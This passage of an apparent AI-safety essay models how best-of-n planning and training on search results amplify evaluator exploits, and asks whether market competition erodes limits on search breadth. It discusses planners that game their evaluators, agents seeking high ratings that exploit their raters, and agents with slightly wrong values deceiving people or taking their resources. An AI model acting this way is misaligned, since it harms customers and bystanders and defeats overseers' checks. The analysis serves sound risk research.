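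Exact checking can also take far more work than finding the idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. Most plans outside mathematics and programming can't be checked exactly.

### How wide search changes the proposer

AlphaGo Zero's training repeatedly adjusted its proposer to match the results of its searches. A simplified version shows how much optimization pressure this can build up. Suppose a planner picks the best of n plans, and its developers then train the proposer to produce each plan exactly as often as the planner chose it. If a fraction F of the original proposals score below some level, a fraction Fⁿ of the new ones do. A second round of search and training raises that fraction to the power n again.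 After r rounds, the proposer produces plans as though it were picking the best of n^r original proposals.

Suppose a planner picks the best of three proposed plans, and the proposer is then trained to suggest plans as often as the planner picks them. After ten such rounds, each suggestion is equivalent to the best of 59,049 plans from the original proposer. The planner has never compared more than three plans at a time. But if the original proposer suggested a plan that exploits a flaw in the scoring one time in a million, and that plan outscores all others, the trained proposer suggests it 5.7 percent of the time. Choosing the best of three from this proposer would raise the figure to 16 percent.

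Real training copies choices less exactly. As in reinforcement learning, a plan this rare might never appear in the training examples, and the network would then have to generalise from similar examples to find it. Training on winning plans can also make proposals less varied, as reinforcement learning often does in language models, leaving later searches fewer distinct plans to choose from. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from how often the search visited each move, which preserved some probability for the runners-up.

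Developers can also train language models on the results of search. A proof verified in Lean or a program that passes its tests makes a good training example, and the next model can learn to produce cheaply what was first found by a search costing thousands of dollars. AlphaEvolve's developers suggested training future language models to reproduce what the full system achieves. Sriraman and Block point out that the usual way of training models to reason at length already samples many answers in parallel to estimate which deserve reward.

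When the checker wrongly accepts a proposal, that proposal also becomes a training example. If good solutions and accepted exploits each make up one proposal in a thousand, half of the accepted examples train the next proposer to exploit the checker. In Go, the results of finished games kept correcting the evaluator as the proposer moved away from human play. A model trained on plans that only looked successful would get no such correction, and it could propose such plans even when the search considers only three candidates.

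## Would competition remove a limit worth keeping?

A developer can keep a planner's lists short and its proposals close to human examples, but doesn't have to. Premise 5 assumes these limits will last. If customers prefer planners without them, developers who keep the limits may lose business until they drop them too.

### Why restraint might lose

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made this kind of argument about a different limit. Some people hoped to keep AI safe by building only tools, which answer questions and leave the acting to people, as a map program suggests routes but doesn't drive. Gwern expects tools to lose to agents, which act by themselves, because users want tasks done and not just advice on how to do them. Human approval also slows a system down. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double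 the speed. When people teamed up with programs in chess events, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

Gwern discusses who acts rather than how many plans a system compares, but requiring a person to read every plan also limits that number. At ten minutes per plan, a person can read 48 plans in an eight-hour day, while an automatic evaluator might score a million. A firm that removes the human reader to save time therefore also removes a limit on search breadth.

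Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can choose to only answer questions. The same reasoning seems to favour wide search, since a planner that can score a million plans can always stop at three. But the planner would have to learn when more search does harm, and it can't learn this from scores that keep rising while quality falls.

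*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a more general reason to expect competition to remove restraint. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI products will meet all three conditions. Search breadth could meet them too, if developers choose different settings, keep the ones used in products that sell, and copy their rivals' settings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, points out that developers already build new models on their most successful ones and imitate other companies' models.

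In a story that Hendrycks calls speculative, companies give AI agents tasks such as planning a marketing campaign. Careful companies add the rule "don't break the law", and less careful ones add "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the looser rule generally do better because they have the extra option of breaking the law when it helps, even if they seldom use it. A human-like proposer similarly handicaps a planner if it rarely suggests unusual plans that would win.

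Competition doesn't always favour wider search. Hendrycks gives the history of chess programs as one example of competition eroding safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, whereas AlphaZero depends on a network that is much harder to understand. But AlphaZero, the better program, searched only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million moves, and it learned to propose moves without using human games. In this case competition weakened human-likeness (premise 3) more than short lists (premise 1).

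A critic of Gwern's essay expected tools and agents to specialise, with large language models trained to predict existing data supplying most of the intelligence. Developers would then compete mainly on how well their models predict, which could keep proposals close to human text for longer.

### How widely would a developer search?

If a developer keeps widening a planner's search as long as customers grow more satisfied, how wide the search gets depends on which of the evaluator's errors customers notice.

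Take the evaluator from earlier that is right about 399 proposals in 400 and gives the remaining one, which is worthless, a perfect score of 1. The true values of the other proposals range evenly from 0 to 1. Let p be the share of worthless proposals, here 1/400, and let d be the damage customers notice when the planner picks one. If d is 1, they see that the plan is worth nothing. If d is 0.1, they think it is worth 0.9. The average quality they perceive is

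(1 − p)ⁿ · n/(n + 1) + [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] · (1 − d).

The first part comes from lists with no worthless plan on them, and the second from lists with at least one. Near the peak, one more candidate improves the best honest plan by about 1/(n + 1)² and adds about p·d of noticed damage. The two are equal when

n + 1 ≈ 1/√(p·d).

The table gives exact results for this evaluator.

| Share of the damage that customers notice | Candidates at which perceived quality peaks | True average value there | Chance of choosing a worthless plan |
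| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | about 20 | 0.91 | 5 percent |
| Half | 28 | 0.90 | 7 percent |
| A tenth | 67 | 0.83 | 15 percent |
| A hundredth | 255 | 0.53 | 47 percent |
| None | no peak | falls toward 0 | rises toward 100 percent |

Even when customers notice just half the damage, the developer searches only slightly too widely, and the average plan loses less than 1% of its value. The loss becomes serious when nearly all the damage is hidden from them.

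If customers notice none of it, only the cost of computing limits the search. If each candidate costs one ten-thousandth of what a perfect plan is worth, the developer stops at about 100 candidates, and the planner chooses a worthless plan 22 percent of the time. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the developer considers about 700 candidates, and the planner chooses a worthless plan 82 percent of the time.

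Competition can turn a small difference in perceived quality into a large lead. Suppose one product scores 20 candidates and another scores 100, and each month the ratio of their customer numbers is multiplied by the ratio of their perceived quality. If customers see only the evaluator's scores, the product with the wider search looks about 4 percent better and gains a tenfold lead in 60 months. If customers see true value, it falls tenfold behind in about 14 months. Real markets move at other speeds, but whether competition favors a search that is too wide still depends on whether customers can tell.

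The same formula gives the breadth that would be best for everyone if d counts all the damage, including damage to people who aren't customers. When the total damage is a hundred times the damage customers notice, the developer searches about ten times as widely as would be best.

A better evaluator also makes wider search attractive, which offsets part of its benefit. At the peak, the chance of choosing an exploiting plan is roughly n·p, or √(p/d). If the evaluator becomes a hundred times less likely to overrate a worthless plan, the developer searches ten times as widely, so the risk falls only tenfold.

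### A proof, a sales campaign and a pension

For a mathematical proof checked in Lean, p is close to zero because Lean rejects practically every wrong proof. The peak is therefore so far out that searching becomes too expensive before the developer reaches it. Customers can also rerun the check themselves. As long as the formal statement captures what the mathematicians meant, a limit on breadth would prevent little harm here and might keep some proofs from being found.

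A search for sales campaigns can produce two kinds of error. If the evaluator overrates a dull advertisement, the firm finds out from sales within weeks, so it has good reason not to search so widely that it picks campaigns that only look promising. But a campaign that misleads buyers may sell very well. Say that one proposed campaign in 400 is misleading and outscores every honest one. It loses the firm a tenth of a perfect campaign's value in refunds, but the total damage, mostly to buyers, is ten times a perfect campaign's value. The combined result for the firm and everyone else would be best if the firm scored five candidates. The firm itself does best by scoring 67, but it then chooses a misleading campaign 15 percent of the time, and the average campaign does more harm than good.

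This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it, as long as the firm keeps whatever setting brings in the most money. A rule that made the firm pay for all the damage would move its most profitable setting back to five. Products can also spread because they are hard to stop using. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that copied TikTok's addictive short clips, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls the general pattern "survival of the most addictive".

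Delay can hide damage even from the customer who suffers it. Someone saving for retirement might ask for a thirty-year plan and judge the adviser after three years. Some investments earn a steady income by insuring other people against a market crash, then lose nearly everything when one comes. If crashes happen in one year out of twenty, 86 percent of three-year periods contain none, and the investments look excellent in those periods. Surveying more customers wouldn't reveal the risk sooner, because they would all lose their money in the same crash. An adviser whose narrower search missed these investments would earn lower returns until the crash, and might lose its customers before then.

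The share of damage that people notice can also shrink over time. Hendrycks expects people to check an AI system's output carefully at first, then stop after months or years without needing to correct it. Gwern also expects users to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Hendrycks adds that a product can spread by merely appearing useful. When people try to reward a model for being right, they reward it for saying what they believe is right, so training can teach it to repeat their mistakes. In the model above, each of these changes lowers d and makes wider search look better.

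### Would a planner restrain itself?

A planner might limit its own search, whatever its developer's incentives. One reader doubted that this limit could survive competition. The reader told Turner that if two AIs competed on equal terms, such as economically with equal starting resources, one built to find the highest-scoring plan of all would beat one that wasn't. Turner thought the opposite was true.

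Turner's reason was that such a search wastes effort guarding the evaluator against inputs that the search itself produces. He added that a planner that can predict the effects of its own thinking wouldn't expect to gain from spending the next few minutes imagining an entity trying to manipulate it. It would think about something more promising and so compete better.

Another commenter made the same point by tracing the planner's steps as a programmer would when debugging. The program lists every plan, passes each one to the evaluator, and returns the plan with the highest score. It predicts what would happen if it carried out each plan, but not what would happen if it chose plans by this method. If it predicted that too, it would find that the method picks a plan that fools its evaluator and is probably poor by the planner's own standards, and it would use a different method. The commenter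 suggested that a future language model might only need to read an article about the optimizer's curse.

The reasoning is convincing about searching every possible plan, but less helpful for deciding whether to score 20 candidates or 1,000. Making that choice well requires an accurate estimate of how often the planner's evaluator goes badly wrong. If the planner estimates that one proposal in a million is a worthless plan with a perfect score, it should score about a thousand candidates. But if the real rate is one in 400, scoring that many will lead it to choose a worthless plan 92 percent of the time.

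In a separate discussion, a critic of Turner's view argued similarly that a planner that skips plans only to save time has no reason to skip the ones that would fool it, and that a planner able to recognise those plans would already be halfway to solving alignment. Like Wentworth, the critic also described designs that find high-scoring plans without listing all of them. Such a planner could get the benefit of a huge search with little computation, so the need to save computation wouldn't by itself make it stop early.

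The critic would accept a limit if someone could measure where to set it. In one suggested design, the planner draws 10,000 possible futures from a learned model and keeps the best, which is about 13 bits of selection. The design is safe if producing a future that fools the evaluator takes more bits than that, but the designers have to find out how many it takes.

Shah told the commenter who had traced the planner's steps that he didn't think reflection favoured agents with values of their own over agents that aim at high ratings. An agent that wants high ratings and can't reflect has no other standard by which its ratings could be mistaken, so it isn't working against its own interests. If it can reflect, it can protect its goal as carefully as any other agent. Shah imagined a man who wants only to believe that he has made many diamonds. Before putting electrodes in his brain to produce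 that belief, the man might study neuroscience for years to make sure that he would still be the person enjoying it.

In the same way, Shah argued, an agent that values real diamonds has to monitor its own concept of a diamond. It might find a way to save energy by allowing a few impurities. Across a fleet of factories, a gain of even 0.001 percent is large, so the agent would spend time working out whether the product would still be diamond. One could equally describe this as searching for errors in its own concept and then defending it against them.

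The commenter conceded that some agents cannot think of their ratings as mistaken. But an agent that values diamonds would try not to fool itself. For example, it might accept a purity of 99.9 percent only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the standard again. An agent that wants high ratings would use reflection to study the evaluator and exploit it more thoroughly. The two agents do differ, but in what each is trying to protect.

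The more serious objection for people affected by the plans is that this kind of restraint protects the agent's values rather than theirs. Shah said that an agent with slightly wrong values would look for chances to deceive people or take their resources, just as an agent that wants high ratings would look for ways to fool its evaluator. The commenter agreed that such an agent wouldn't care about the gap between its values and ours. It would only have a reason to stop its values from drifting further.

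In the model, a planner that reflects on its search counts only the damage it cares about. If the planner in the sales example values only revenue, it will avoid campaigns that don't sell, but buyers who feel cheated will matter to it only if they ask for refunds. It would stop at 67 candidates, as the firm would. Self-restraint and competition therefore tend to protect against the same errors, those that harm whoever is planning.

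Reflection might loosen a planner's habits. Turner described a child who values working hard. One reader imagined sending him to live on an island with a grandmother who never disciplines him, and with recorded lessons instead of school. His classroom habits wouldn't cover this situation, but he could still do well if he made hard work an explicit goal and looked for plans to achieve it. The reader expected mature AI systems to turn all their values into explicit goals and then maximise the result. Another commenter thought that the old habits would still determine decisions, and that few people who adopt a moral theory really give up their earlier values. If the first reader is right, competition would favour planners that pursue their goals more deliberately, because they cope better with unfamiliar situations, though they wouldn't necessarily score more plans.

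A planner's narrow search may not limit how hard the overall process optimizes, because a developer can run the planner a thousand times and keep the plan with the highest score. Each run might consider only three ideas, but the final plan would still be the best of a thousand.

### A pledge to pause development

A developer recently loosened a limit on when it would pause development. The limit didn't concern how widely planners search, but the case is still useful because the developer faced the same temptation to drop a limit that held it back.

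A new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the argument that developers keep a limit that slows them down only while they can do so without falling behind. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have lost customers by keeping the pledge, since a company can loosen its rules because it overestimates the competition.

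The model of hidden errors suggests that competition weakens some limits faster than others. If an AI system attacked another company, the damage would be public, quick and easy to trace to the system's developer, so the developer would have its own reasons to be cautious. If a system gave slightly overconfident pension advice, the damage would be slow, scattered and hard to attribute, so its developer would have much less reason to hold it back.

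Independent testers could reduce the problem by making more of the damage visible. In the example of the worthless plans, if customers noticed a tenth of the damage instead of a hundredth, the developer would cut the search from 255 candidates to 67 without anyone imposing a limit.
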